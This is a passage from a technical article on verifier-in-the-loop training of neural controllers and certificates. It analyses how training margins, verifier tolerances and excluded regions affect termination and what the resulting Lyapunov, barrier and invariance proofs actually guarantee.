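| 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The extra work recovered two of the 40 failures and took a median of 7 seconds per network on the middle region. Most of the remaining networks there also used up the higher limit, so their correctness is unknown. On the largest region, the median check ended within 0.002 seconds. A quick test at sample points probably rejected most of those networks, in which case they needed better training rather than more boxes.

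The comparison was exploratory, since Preciado chose the higher limit after seeing the first results. It also included a version that trained only on its initial points and received none from the verifier. That version did equally well under the lower limit, with 20, 0 and 0 proofs, and the higher limit added no more. The verifier's feedback may have helped slightly on the middle region, but two networks are too few to tell.

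### Separating real violations from a coarse grid

Earlier loops dealt with this problem in other ways. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues train a function V of the state that must fall on average at every step until a randomly disturbed system reaches a target region. Their grid verifier requires an average fall of more than τK, where K is a constant built from the Lipschitz constants of V, the controller and the system. They include τK in the training loss and add a penalty when the Lipschitz constant of V gets too large.

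Preciado suggests a similar loss, ReLU(γLτ − g) with L recomputed as the parameters change, but does not test it. Lechner and colleagues set τ to 0.1 in the loss, while the verifier's final grids had a τ of 0.002 or 0.01, so they trained for far more slack than verification required. They obtained proofs for both of their test systems, after two and four rounds.

Their verifier can also refine the grid by itself. If V falls on average at every grid point, but by less than τK at some of them, the verifier splits the failing cells into cells a tenth as wide. On an inverted pendulum, this refinement reduced the rounds from five to two and the total time from 2,020 to 176 seconds. On the other system, it did not reduce the number of rounds and raised the time from 559 to 3,007 seconds. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the system.

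*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds this distinction into the loop. A "hard violation" is a grid point where the condition itself fails, not just the stricter version with the margin. As long as there are none, the verifier refines the grid without retraining the network, using the size of the shortfall to calculate how much to shrink each cell. Once it finds a hard violation, it sends all the current violations to training. The example with a minimum of 0.07 has no hard violation, so this loop would refine the grid and finish.

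The paper also reduces the Lipschitz constant L without weakening what the verifier proves. The original method needs a function that is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe ones, where ρ is the required probability of success. For ρ = 0.999999, the function has to rise from 1 to 1,000,000. Its logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8, which allows a much smaller L.

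A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant L also helps. For one small example network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 10, while *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* obtains 4. With the same grid, the margin the verifier requires for that network would fall by 60%.

Training on the verifier's bound, as in the barrier method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, removes the mismatch between what training optimizes and what the verifier checks. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) applies the idea to contraction metrics, computing bounds on separate pieces of the state space.

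### How far the experiments reach

The argument for the stall band applies to any loop whose loss is zero above m and whose verifier has looseness greater than the network's slack. The frequencies are much less general, because they come from one author's experiments on systems with two or three state variables. Most of the models are polynomials, and the neural ones have six hidden units.

The loops also failed on problems that a short hand calculation can solve. Preciado constructed the main test system so that a suitable metric was known to exist, and later showed that a constant matrix with 12 and 1 on its diagonal satisfies the condition on the whole region. Another constant matrix works for the smallest region of the generator model. These problems are useful for studying the failure, but they don't show that anyone needed a learned metric.

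Refining the grid worked best here, but it soon requires too many points as the number of state variables grows. If the median ratio of 0.0057 stayed the same in higher dimensions, a sufficient grid would need about 250,000 points for two state variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4 × 10¹⁷ for six. Splitting boxes only where necessary can postpone the problem. On three of the two-dimensional networks, this needed between 47 and 121 boxes and at most 0.12 seconds, while the grid check took about 3 seconds. With three variables, however, nine of the 20 runs reached the limit of 12,000 boxes.

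## How do margins and tolerances force the loop to stop?

A training margin or a verifier tolerance forces the loop to stop because it keeps each new counterexample a minimum distance from all earlier ones, and a bounded input set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. This holds for any genuine counterexample, not just the worst one, so the loop also stops with early-exit verifiers, which can otherwise keep it running forever.

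### The separation argument

Suppose training has reached g(θₖ, xᵢ) ≥ m at all the stored points x₁, …, xₖ. The verifier ignores violations of up to t, so if it finds another counterexample xₖ₊₁, then g(θₖ, xₖ₊₁) < −t. For every stored point xᵢ,

g(θₖ, xᵢ) − g(θₖ, xₖ₊₁) > m + t.

Suppose also that g has Lipschitz constant L in x, so that its values at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. If those values differ by more than m + t, the inputs are more than (m + t)/L apart. If the same L holds for every network the loop produces, any two counterexamples are therefore more than (m + t)/L apart.

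To count them, let X be the unit box, with n inputs that each range from 0 to 1, and measure distance along the coordinate that differs most (the maximum norm). Cut each side of the box into ⌈L/(m + t)⌉ equal parts, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The resulting small boxes have sides no longer than (m + t)/L, so no two counterexamples fit into the same one. The loop therefore finds at most

⌈L/(m + t)⌉ⁿ

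counterexamples. The next verification proves g ≥ −t on all of X.

The proof applies to neural networks because it doesn't use J or require g to be convex or linear in θ. It is also consistent with the earlier non-termination results for early-exit verifiers, because in those results m and t were both 0 and the minimum distance was also 0.

The bound is usually far too large to predict a running time. With five inputs, L = 10 and m + t = 0.01, it allows 10¹⁵ counterexamples, and halving m + t multiplies this by 32. With the margin of 10⁻⁴ that Boetius and colleagues used to repair networks, it allows 10²⁵. That margin rules out an endless run if the other assumptions hold, but the bound doesn't explain why their repairs finished within hours.

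Larger violations force the points farther apart, so fewer can fit. If g is −v at the new counterexample, its distance to every stored point is at least (m + v)/L. This is one reason to look for large violations even when finding any violation each round would guarantee that the loop stops.

### The θ − x example with a gap of 0.01

In the example with g(θ,x) = θ − x and x between 0 and 1, L is 1. If m + t = 0.01, the loop finds at most 100 counterexamples.

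With m = 0.01 and no tolerance, training sets θ to the largest stored x plus 0.01. The sequence that kept the loop below 1/2 now ends after its eighth point, 0.4. That point sets θ to 0.41, so the ninth point, about 0.409, is no longer a violation. The verifier has to return a point above θ instead, and each new counterexample raises θ by more than 0.01. A verifier that always picks a violation just above θ can still return all 100 counterexamples the bound allows, so the bound is exact here.

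How the loop divides the 0.01 between margin and tolerance affects where θ ends:

| Margin m | Tolerance t | Final θ | Proved for all x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | Between 1 and 1.01 | g ≥ 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | Between 0.995 and 1.005 | g ≥ −0.005 |
| 0 | 0.01 | Between 0.99 and 1 | g ≥ −0.01 |

Using only the margin gives an exact guarantee but may push θ further than necessary. Using only the tolerance may let the loop end at θ = 0.99, where the property is false for every x above 0.99.

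If training always finds the best θ under its constraints, a margin can increase the final J only by a limited amount. Any θ with g ≥ m on all of X satisfies those constraints, so the final J is at most the lowest J among such θ. In the example, this upper bound is 1.01, while the best exact repair has J = 1.

Optimisation researchers reduce this drawback by shrinking the margin as the algorithm runs. *A Hybrid Discretization Algorithm with Guaranteed Feasibility* builds on an earlier algorithm by Mitsos that tightens the stored constraints. Under mild assumptions, its hybrid algorithm finds in finitely many steps a solution that satisfies every one of the infinitely many constraints and is within a chosen distance of the best objective value.

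### How the loop can escape the bound

The separation argument assumes a single L for all rounds, a learner that always reaches m, a verifier that always decides, and genuine counterexamples. If any of these fails, the loop may run forever or stop without a proof.

**A growing Lipschitz constant.** Take g(θ,x) = max(θx, −θ) − 1 for x between 0 and 1, with m = 0.01 and J = ReLU(−θ). At θ = −1.01, g is at least 0.01 everywhere. But J is 0 for every θ ≥ 0, so training can stay on the positive side:

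- From θ = 0, an early-exit verifier returns x = 1/2, and training moves to θ = 2.02.
- The verifier returns x = 1/4, where g is −0.495, and training moves to θ = 4.04.
- The verifier returns x = 1/8, where g is again −0.495, and training moves to θ = 8.08.

This can go on forever, even though every counterexample is genuine and training always reaches the margin. For positive θ, L equals θ, so L doubles in every round and the minimum distance halves. Limiting θ to between −100 and 100 ends this run after seven counterexamples, because x = 1/128 would require θ = 129.28 and training has to switch to a negative value. An optimal verifier would need at most two counterexamples, since x = 0 is the worst input for every positive θ.

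By the same separation argument, once the loop has found K counterexamples, the largest L so far must exceed (m + t)(K^(1/n) − 1). L must therefore grow without limit for the loop to run forever, but this growth can be very slow when there are many inputs. With five inputs and m + t = 0.01, 100,000 counterexamples require only L > 0.09.

If training leaves g below −t at a stored point, the verifier can return that point again, at a distance of 0. Suppose training in the θ − x example minimises |θ| + 0.5·ReLU(0.01 − (θ − x)) with x = 1 as the only stored point. Raising θ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the first term and takes only 0.5 off the second, so θ stays at 0 in every round. If g reaches only some value a below m at the stored points, the argument still works with a in place of m, as long as a + t is positive.

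The margin may also be impossible to reach. Suppose θ can't exceed 1. Then θ = 1 satisfies the property, but a margin of 0.01 at x = 1 would need θ = 1.01. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) suggests halving the margin and repeating the search when no candidates remain. Halving helps only if some θ satisfies the property with a positive margin, which no θ does in this example.

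When the verifier times out or returns "unknown", it adds no counterexample, so the loop can stall long before it reaches the bound. The bound limits the number of counterexamples but not the time each verification takes.

At a spurious counterexample, g is at least 0, so its value there need not differ from its value at a stored point by more than m + t. If g is already at least m at the spurious counterexample, training changes nothing, and the verifier may return the same point in every round.

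The argument also holds only if the loop keeps all its stored points. If training drops some of them, g can fall below m there, and later counterexamples may lie close to the dropped points.

### Counting candidates instead of counterexamples

The same reasoning works in parameter space. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) applies it to designs that must satisfy their constraints under every permitted variation in the problem's data. The method alternates between optimising the design for a finite set of variations and searching for the worst new one, and stops when the largest violation is within a tolerance.

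Candidate θₖ has g(θₖ, xₖ) < −t, and every later candidate θⱼ has g(θⱼ, xₖ) ≥ 0, so the two values differ by more than t. If g changes by at most G per unit of distance in θ, any two candidates are more than t/G apart. When all the candidates lie in a ball of radius R and θ has d parameters, Mutapcic and Boyd conclude that the loop ends after at most (RG/t + 1)ᵈ rounds.

This formula needs a correction. The proof surrounds each candidate with a ball of diameter t/G, so that the balls don't overlap, but then uses t/G as the radius when it computes their volume. The corrected bound is

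(2RG/t + 1)ᵈ.

In the θ − x example, θ lies between 0 and 1, so R is 0.5 and G is 1. With t = 0.01, the printed formula gives a limit of 51 rounds and the corrected one gives 101. A verifier that returns arbitrary violations above 0.01 can take 99 rounds, more than the printed limit. Mutapcic and Boyd assume a verifier that finds the worst violation, which would finish this example in one round, but their proof requires only that each violation exceed the tolerance. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) adapts their result to a ReLU network and includes the missing factor of 2.

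For neural networks, counting counterexamples usually gives a much smaller bound, because its exponent is the number of inputs rather than the number of parameters. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Counting counterexamples requires a bounded input set and a limit on how fast g changes with x, while the argument based on parameters requires bounded parameters and a limit on how fast g changes with θ.

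#### Margins that rule out whole groups of candidates

*Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* proves a similar result with a margin instead of a tolerance. It searches for a function that tells a controller when to switch between operating modes, and the function's unknown coefficients correspond to θ. After each counterexample, later candidates must satisfy the violated condition by a margin, which excludes a ball of fixed radius around the rejected candidate. If the permitted coefficients form a closed and bounded set, the search must eventually either find a solution or run out of candidates. The worst-case number of rounds still grows exponentially with the number of unknown coefficients.

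*Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) shows why a loop that excludes failing regions may also need a margin to stop. Its method removes a ball of control inputs around each input that fails, with a radius that depends on how badly that input fails. The balls become arbitrarily small near the boundary between failing and acceptable inputs, so finitely many may never cover all the failing inputs. The method can finish because it also discards some acceptable inputs that succeed by no more than a chosen ε.

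#### Far fewer rounds in practice

A loop that provably ends can still be impractical. The first version of the switched-controller method failed on most of its benchmarks because it produced too many counterexamples, and the solvers kept returning similar candidates and counterexamples.

The remedy was to look for large violations first. The verifier searches for a violation of at least γ and lowers γ when it finds none, until γ reaches 0. This works like a temporary tolerance, and the counterexamples lie further apart while γ is large. The last search uses γ = 0, so the tolerance doesn't weaken the final guarantee.

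In one experiment, Mutapcic and Boyd used the loop to choose complex weights for 40 antennas whose exact positions were uncertain. It reached a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in 20 rounds and had a very good design after 10. The 40 complex weights make 80 real variables, so the corrected bound would exceed 10³²⁰ rounds even with 2RG = 1.

Convex problems have a much better bound. Oustry and Cerulli's method satisfies all the constraints only in the limit, but adding a tolerance t makes the loop stop. Under their conditions, the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/t, so halving t only doubles the bound. Networks with hidden layers don't meet these conditions.

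In that setting, the verifier always finds a violation at least 1 − δ times as large as the worst one, so its error shrinks as the worst violation shrinks. If the loop stops when the returned violation is at most t, the worst violation can be as large as t/(1 − δ), which is 0.1 for t = 0.01 and δ = 0.9. The looseness of a network verifier doesn't normally shrink with the violation, so it needs separate treatment.

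### How much looseness a margin can absorb

A margin and a tolerance can also make up for a loose verifier. If g is at least m on all of X, a verifier with looseness e computes a lower bound of at least m − e. It accepts any bound of at least −t, so it is sure to prove the network when

m + t ≥ e.

For the frozen network from the previous section, with m = 0.05 and a looseness of up to 0.10, a tolerance of 0.05 would have been enough to stop the loop. However, the verifier would have proved only g ≥ −0.05, even though the property held with a margin of 0.05.

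Training ensures g ≥ m only at the stored points, so the rule doesn't by itself guarantee a proof. If every input in X lies within ρ of a stored point, then g is at least m − Lρ throughout X, and a proof is guaranteed once m + t ≥ e + Lρ.

Looseness affects the separation argument too. Suppose the verifier reports a point whenever its lower bound is below −t, and the true value of g at that point is at most e above the bound. Then g is below e − t at the reported point and at least m at the stored ones. If m + t is greater than e, the reported points lie more than

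(m + t − e)/L

apart, whether they are genuine or not. Spurious points can't keep this loop running forever, because g is below m at each of them and training still has something to correct. In the θ − x example with m = 0.01, t = 0 and e = 0.005, the limit rises from 100 reported points to 200. The assumption about the reported point is an extra one, since e by definition only compares the lower bound with the true minimum of g.

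The user can meet the condition by raising m, raising t or reducing e, which usually takes more verification time. Preciado's *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* describes a way to reduce e on a grid without adding points. Let Dᵢ limit how fast g changes along coordinate i, and let r be half the width of a grid cell. Between an input and its nearest grid point, g can change by at most

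r(D₁ + … + Dₙ).

The bound used in the main experiments, r√n·√(D₁² + … + Dₙ²), is never smaller than the new bound and can be √n times as large. If g depends on only one of two coordinates, the new bound reduces the required margin by about 29%.

### Controlling the error on both sides

Some verifiers use numerical solvers that answer questions about inequalities only up to a small error. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define exactly what such a solver can promise. Given a formula and a number δ > 0, it must return one of two answers:

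- "Unsat" means that no values of the variables satisfy the formula.
- "δ-sat" means that some values satisfy a weakened version, in which every inequality may fail by up to δ.

If both statements are true, the solver may return either. Gao and colleagues call such a procedure δ-complete. No algorithm can exactly decide all such formulas if they may contain functions like sine, but δ-complete procedures exist when the variables have bounded ranges. The proof resembles the separation argument. It covers the permitted values with a finite grid so fine that each function changes by less than δ/4 between nearby points, then evaluates the functions at each grid point.

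A verifier can ask such a solver for an input with g(θ,x) < 0. The answer "unsat" proves the property exactly. But "δ-sat" guarantees only an input with g(θ,x) ≤ δ, which may satisfy the property and so not rule out θ. In the θ − x example with δ = 0.01 and no training margin, the correct value θ = 1 gives g = 0 at x = 1. The solver may return x = 1 in every round, though training has nothing to correct. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) also warns that a spurious counterexample can keep the loop going after it has found a solution.

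Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, solve this by asking for a larger violation than they need. The solver looks for an input with g(θ,x) ≤ −ε and works with a precision of δ′. Each possible answer sets one condition:

- If the solver returns an input, its error allows g to be as high as −ε + δ′. The counterexample is certain to be genuine if this is below 0, which requires δ′ < ε.
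- If the solver answers "unsat", no input has g ≤ −ε, so g > −ε on all of X. The procedure has to establish g ≥ −δ, and ε < δ ensures this.

Together they give the ordering

0 < δ′ < ε < δ.

In their experiments, Kong and colleagues set δ′ to 0.98δ and ε to 0.99δ. For δ = 0.01, the solver looks for g ≤ −0.0099 with a precision of 0.0098, and its answer depends on the worst violation:

| Worst violation of the current network | Possible answers |
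|---|---|
| None, or less than 0.0001 | Proof |
| At least 0.0001 but less than 0.0099 | Proof or genuine counterexample |
| 0.0099 or more | Genuine counterexample |

At θ = 1 the solver now has to answer "unsat", and the loop ends.

The ordering δ′ < ε matches the condition m + t > e, with no training margin (m = 0), a tolerance of t = ε and a looseness of e = δ′. In a repair loop with these settings, returned points would have g ≤ −0.0001, so without a training margin they would lie at least 0.0001/L apart. In the θ − x example, that allows about 10,000 counterexamples. A training margin of 0.01 brings the limit back to 100. A smaller δ′ would also widen the gap, but the solver would need higher precision.

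### Why shrinking boxes of parameters ends the search

Kong and colleagues ask whether some θ satisfies g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for every x. This is the repair problem without J. Their procedure never proposes a single candidate θ. It starts with a box that contains all permitted parameters and repeats these steps:

- It looks for an input x and a θ in the box that together give a clear violation.
- It uses x to cut away parts of the box where g(θ,x) ≥ 0 cannot hold.
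- When cutting makes no more progress, it splits the box in half and treats each half separately.
- It discards empty boxes and stops with "δ-sat" when a box is small enough, or with "unsat" when none remain.

Cutting never removes a θ that satisfies the property. It must also end, because every split shrinks the boxes and they have a minimum size. In the θ − x example with θ between 0 and 1.5, eight halvings produce at most 256 boxes, each narrower than 0.01. Counterexamples speed this up. With the settings above, each one raises the lower end of the box by at least 0.0001, and the counterexample x = 0.8 removes every θ below 0.8 at once.

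Without the two-sided error control, a spurious counterexample removes nothing, and the procedure has to rely on splitting alone. It may then reach a tiny box and wrongly report "δ-sat" when the box contains no θ with g ≥ −δ. This error is more serious than the wasted round that a spurious point causes in a repair loop.

Larger violations help this method as well. After finding a counterexample, Kong and colleagues use a local optimiser to make the violation larger, so that the point cuts away more of the box. This sped up 21 of the 24 optimisation problems they tested, all written as questions of the same form. The time for the four-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test with many local minima, fell from 8.2 to 0.19 seconds. The procedure also found a Lyapunov function with three unknown coefficients for a pendulum in 44 seconds, with δ = 0.05.

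The termination proof doesn't carry over to gradient training. A gradient step changes θ without removing any region of the parameter space, so later steps can return to parameters that the verifier has already rejected. The stored points would prevent this only if the learner always satisfied the constraints they impose. Tracking boxes of parameters instead is impractical for a network. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 13,000 parameters, and halving the range of each one once would produce about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

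A gradient-based loop can still use the strengthened query, because strengthening changes only the condition the verifier checks. Every returned point is then a genuine counterexample, and the separation argument limits their number if L stays bounded and training reaches its margin.

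## What does the final guarantee lose?

Training with a margin does not weaken the final guarantee. A verifier tolerance of t weakens it by t everywhere, and excluding part of X removes it entirely for that part. Users accept these losses because tolerances, like margins, limit the number of rounds, and because a verifier may never decide the excluded inputs. They can also tighten the rule before a tolerant check, which restores the original property but requires the network to satisfy it with room to spare.

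| Device | What "proved" means | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Training margin m | g ≥ 0 on all of X | Higher J, and possibly no network that reaches m |
| Verifier tolerance t | g ≥ −t on all of X | The network may break the rule by up to t anywhere |
| Excluded region R | g ≥ 0 on X outside R | Anything may happen inside R |
| Rule tightened by t, then checked with tolerance t | g ≥ 0 on all of X | The network may need slack of t |

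If g has Lipschitz constant L, the guarantee in the third row is slightly stronger. When every point of R lies within r of a point where the verifier proved g ≥ 0, g is at least −Lr throughout R, so excluding R amounts to allowing a tolerance of Lr there.

### Margins that no network can reach

A training margin usually raises J, but under some rules no network can reach the margin, because g cannot exceed 0 at one of the permitted inputs. Suppose a controller's output must be at least 0 for x ≥ 0 and at most 0 for x ≤ 0. Every network that obeys this rule outputs exactly 0 at x = 0, so a margin of 0.01 is impossible there.

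Requiring a margin m causes the same problem for monotonicity. If f has Lipschitz constant L, f(x′) − f(x) cannot reach m when x and x′ are closer together than m/L, and training can respond only by making f steeper. A margin that grows with distance, f(x′) − f(x) ≥ m(x′ − x), avoids this but forces f to rise everywhere. The network that estimates how many records match a query would then be wrong wherever a wider query matches no additional records.

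### Tightening the rule first

Kong and colleagues define two operations on a rule. Strengthening by t replaces g ≥ 0 with g ≥ t, and weakening by t replaces it with g ≥ −t. If a verifier with tolerance t proves the strengthened rule, then g − t ≥ −t, which simplifies to the original rule, g ≥ 0.

If training also targets the strengthened rule, the loop behaves like one with a training margin of t and an exact verifier. Otherwise, it may freeze in a stall band. Strengthening the rule is useful when the solver's tolerance cannot be 0. If t is only a threshold the user chose, setting it to 0 is simpler.

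Strengthening the rule doesn't work for equalities. The rule f = 0 consists of f ≥ 0 and −f ≥ 0. Weakening both gives |f| ≤ t, but strengthening both would require f ≥ t and f ≤ −t at once, which is impossible for t > 0. The designer must either accept the tolerance or build the equality into the network. For example, defining the output as |N(x) − N(0)| makes it 0 at x = 0 for any network N.

Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, tighten a rule to allow for disturbances instead of solver error. They train a function h of a system's state so that, from any state with h ≥ 0, some control input keeps h ≥ 0 after the next step. An unknown disturbance of size at most w can lower h by at most Lw, where L is the Lipschitz constant of h. Their verifier therefore requires h to be at least Lw after the undisturbed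 step, which makes the safety guarantee exact for every permitted disturbance.

In their two-variable example, w is 0.04, and the coefficients of the final h give an L of about 2.7. The surplus is therefore about 0.11, a tenth of the maximum of h.

Their verifier also stops splitting a box once it is small enough and returns the midpoint as a possible counterexample, so it may reject a valid h but never accepts an invalid one. Limited precision weakens the guarantee only if the verifier counts undecided cases as proved.

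### The same tolerance for different rules

A tolerance of 0.001 can be negligible or fatal, depending on the rule:

| Rule | Satisfaction value g | What g ≥ −0.001 allows |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays at or below 5 | 5 − f(x) | Outputs up to 5.001 |
| The correct class scores highest | Its score minus the best other score | A wrong class wherever the gap is between −0.001 and 0 |
| f never falls, checked on pairs | f(x′) − f(x) | A total fall of 0.001 |
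| f never falls, checked by its slope | f′(x) | A fall of 0.001·D over a range D |
| The state never leaves x ≤ 1 | −dx/dt at x = 1 | Leaving at once and drifting any distance |

For a classifier, the tolerance limits how much higher a wrong class can score than the correct one, but not how many inputs are misclassified. A network with a gap of −0.0005 at every input would pass the check and misclassify everything. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 changes no classification but turns a gap of −0.5 into −0.0005, so the tolerance means little unless the user also knows the scale of the scores.

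For monotonicity, how much the guarantee weakens depends on how the user writes the rule. Checking pairs of inputs limits the total drop in the output to t, however far apart the inputs are. Checking the slope is simpler because it needs only one input at a time, but small drops add up. For example, a slope of −0.001 over a range of 100 lowers the output by 0.1.

### Staying inside a safe set

An invariance proof shows that a system that starts in a safe set never leaves it. If the safe set is x ≤ 1, it is enough to check that dx/dt ≤ 0 at the boundary x = 1, which means the state does not move outward there.

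With a tolerance of t, the check becomes dx/dt ≤ t. The system dx/dt = t passes it, but a state that starts at 1 leaves the safe set at once and reaches 1 + tT after time T. If t is 10⁻⁶ per second, x is about 1.09 after a day and passes 2 within twelve days. The state could also drift faster than this once it is outside the safe set, because the check limits dx/dt only at the boundary.

A different condition makes the same tolerance almost harmless. Li and colleagues use a barrier function h that is at least 0 on the safe set, here h = 1 − x, and require dh/dt ≥ −αh for some α > 0. With a tolerance t, this becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh − t. The right-hand side is 0 at h = −t/α, so h cannot fall below that value. With α = 1 and t = 10⁻⁶, x never exceeds 1.000001. This bound holds only if the verifier also checks the condition on the thin strip between h = 0 and h = −t/α. Li and colleagues require the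 condition only where h ≥ 0, so adding a tolerance to their version would allow the same escape as before.

Tightening the condition at the boundary to dx/dt ≤ −t restores exact invariance, because a verifier with tolerance t then still proves dx/dt ≤ 0. The stricter condition excludes safe systems that move along the boundary without being pushed inward. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) uses a similar margin to define a δ-robust barrier function, which proves safety even if the real dynamics differ from the model by up to δ.

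Requiring the surplus may not lose any proofs. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model proposes barrier and Lyapunov functions as formulas. The tool verifies them with solvers or with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of its barrier functions is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², for a system that must stay in the disc where B ≥ 0. Lean proved that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the edge of the disc, so the user could have tightened the rule on this rate by up to 0.3 without losing the proof.

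### Why stability proofs fail at the equilibrium

Asymptotic stability means that a system that starts near an equilibrium, a state where it would stay at rest, remains nearby and converges to it. With the equilibrium at 0, the standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the equilibrium and, everywhere else, positive and strictly decreasing over time.

The system's state doesn't change at the equilibrium, x = 0, so V doesn't change there either, whatever the parameters are. The satisfaction value for the decrease condition is the negative of V's rate of change, so it is 0 at the equilibrium and close to 0 nearby. Excluding only the equilibrium doesn't help, because the value still approaches 0 as x does.

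For dx/dt = −x with V = x², V changes at a rate of 2x·(−x) = −2x². On a box from −w to w, interval bounds treat the factors 2x and −x separately, which puts the rate between −2w² and 2w². Halving the box divides both limits by four, but the upper limit stays positive, so repeated halving never proves that V decreases. As *LyZNet* (2024) explains, the solver dReal returns a "counterexample" close to the equilibrium for inequalities of this kind. dReal is δ-complete and uses conservative interval bounds to allow for numerical errors.

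A loop that requires the strict condition everywhere would receive the same kind of spurious counterexample every round. Most methods exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or allow a small tolerance.

### What an excluded neighbourhood leaves open

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. The training loss penalises negative values of V, positive rates of change and any value of V(0) other than 0. dReal then searches for a state where V ≤ 0 or V does not decrease, but only among states with

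x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε.

The excluded ball has radius √ε, which can be much larger than ε suggests. In their final checks, ε was 0.04 for an inverted pendulum and 0.01 for the other systems:

| System | Excluded radius | Radius of the region in which V is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Chang and colleagues describe disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant, but for the pendulum the ball includes angles of up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. During training they used ε = 0.25, which excludes a ball of radius 0.5. The final region for the two-link robot also has a radius of 0.5, so that result depends on the later check with the smaller ball.

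They conclude that the controlled systems are provably stable, but their check doesn't imply stability at the equilibrium. A simple system shows why:

dx/dt = 0.0025x − x³, with V = x².

V changes at a rate of 2x²(0.0025 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| is at least 0.1, so the system passes the check with ε = 0.01. But 0 is an unstable equilibrium, because nearby states move away from it and settle at 0.05 or −0.05.

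Let c₁ be the largest value of V on the excluded ball, and let c₂ be a larger value for which the set V ≤ c₂ lies inside the verified region. The check still proves that V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and c₂, so every trajectory that starts in V ≤ c₂ enters the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

That set can be much wider than the ball. If V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the ball has radius 0.1, then c₁ is 1, reached at x₂ = 0.1. The set V ≤ 1 extends to x₁ = 1, ten times as far as the ball. A user who wants to know how close the system gets to the equilibrium should check the size of this set rather than ε.

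For the two-link robot and a model aircraft called the Caltech ducted fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Their results for these systems therefore include a tolerance as well as an excluded ball. dReal's own precision δ does not weaken the guarantee, because an "unsat" answer is exact.

Excluding a neighbourhood has some theoretical support. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that a neural network can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions except on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A smaller ball is therefore always possible in principle, but the result doesn't cover behaviour inside it.

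### What a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ proves

Li and colleagues use both devices. In their introductory example for systems that move in discrete steps, V must change by less than a small tolerance t in each step. Taken alone, this condition would allow V to rise by almost t every time. With t = 10⁻⁶, V could grow by nearly 1 over a million steps.

Their code checks a stronger condition, which also requires V to fall by a fixed fraction κ. With κ = 0.1 and t = 10⁻⁶, the value after one step satisfies

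V(next) < 0.9·V(now) + 10⁻⁶.

As long as the state stays in the box that the verifier checked, repeating this k times gives

V(after k steps) < 0.9ᵏ·V(start) + 10⁻⁵.

V therefore ends up at or below t/κ, here 10⁻⁵, or arbitrarily close to it, but it need not reach 0. If V is the squared distance to the equilibrium, a value of 10⁻⁵ means a remaining distance of about 0.003. If V is only 0.0001 times the squared distance, the same value means a distance of about 0.3. As with classification scores, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of V.

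The tolerance t also limits which starting regions the proof can cover. A state with V below ρ is guaranteed to stay below ρ if 0.9ρ + 10⁻⁶ ≤ ρ, or in general if t ≤ κρ.

For continuous time, they instead leave out the states where V is below c₁. The verifier checks that dV/dt ≤ −κV wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂, and that the system cannot leave through the sides of the box. Every trajectory that starts in V ≤ c₂ therefore enters V ≤ c₁ and stays there. It enters within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, which is about 46 time units for c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1.

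Unlike Chang and colleagues, Li and colleagues state this weaker conclusion as their theorem. They add that it "essentially" establishes convergence to the equilibrium, since the inner set is small in practice. That may be good enough for an engineer, but the system above also meets these conditions if c₁ is 0.01, and it settles at 0.05.

### Proving the inner part separately

A second proof for the excluded neighbourhood can restore the guarantee of convergence to the equilibrium itself. It has to cover the whole inner set that the first proof shows trajectories reach, not just the ball that the solver skipped.

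Convergence from the excluded box to the equilibrium is easiest to prove if the system is exactly linear near the equilibrium. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) makes the box small enough to fit inside the linear piece around the equilibrium. A solver proves that trajectories reach the box, and a standard test on the linear system's matrix proves that they then converge.

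Other systems are only approximately linear. LyZNet and *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) write them as dx/dt = Ax + q(x), where q contains the nonlinear terms. Both use a quadratic function, V = xᵀPx, near the equilibrium. The linear part makes V fall at a rate of at least λ‖x‖² for some λ > 0, so it remains to show that

2xᵀPq(x) ≤ r‖x‖²

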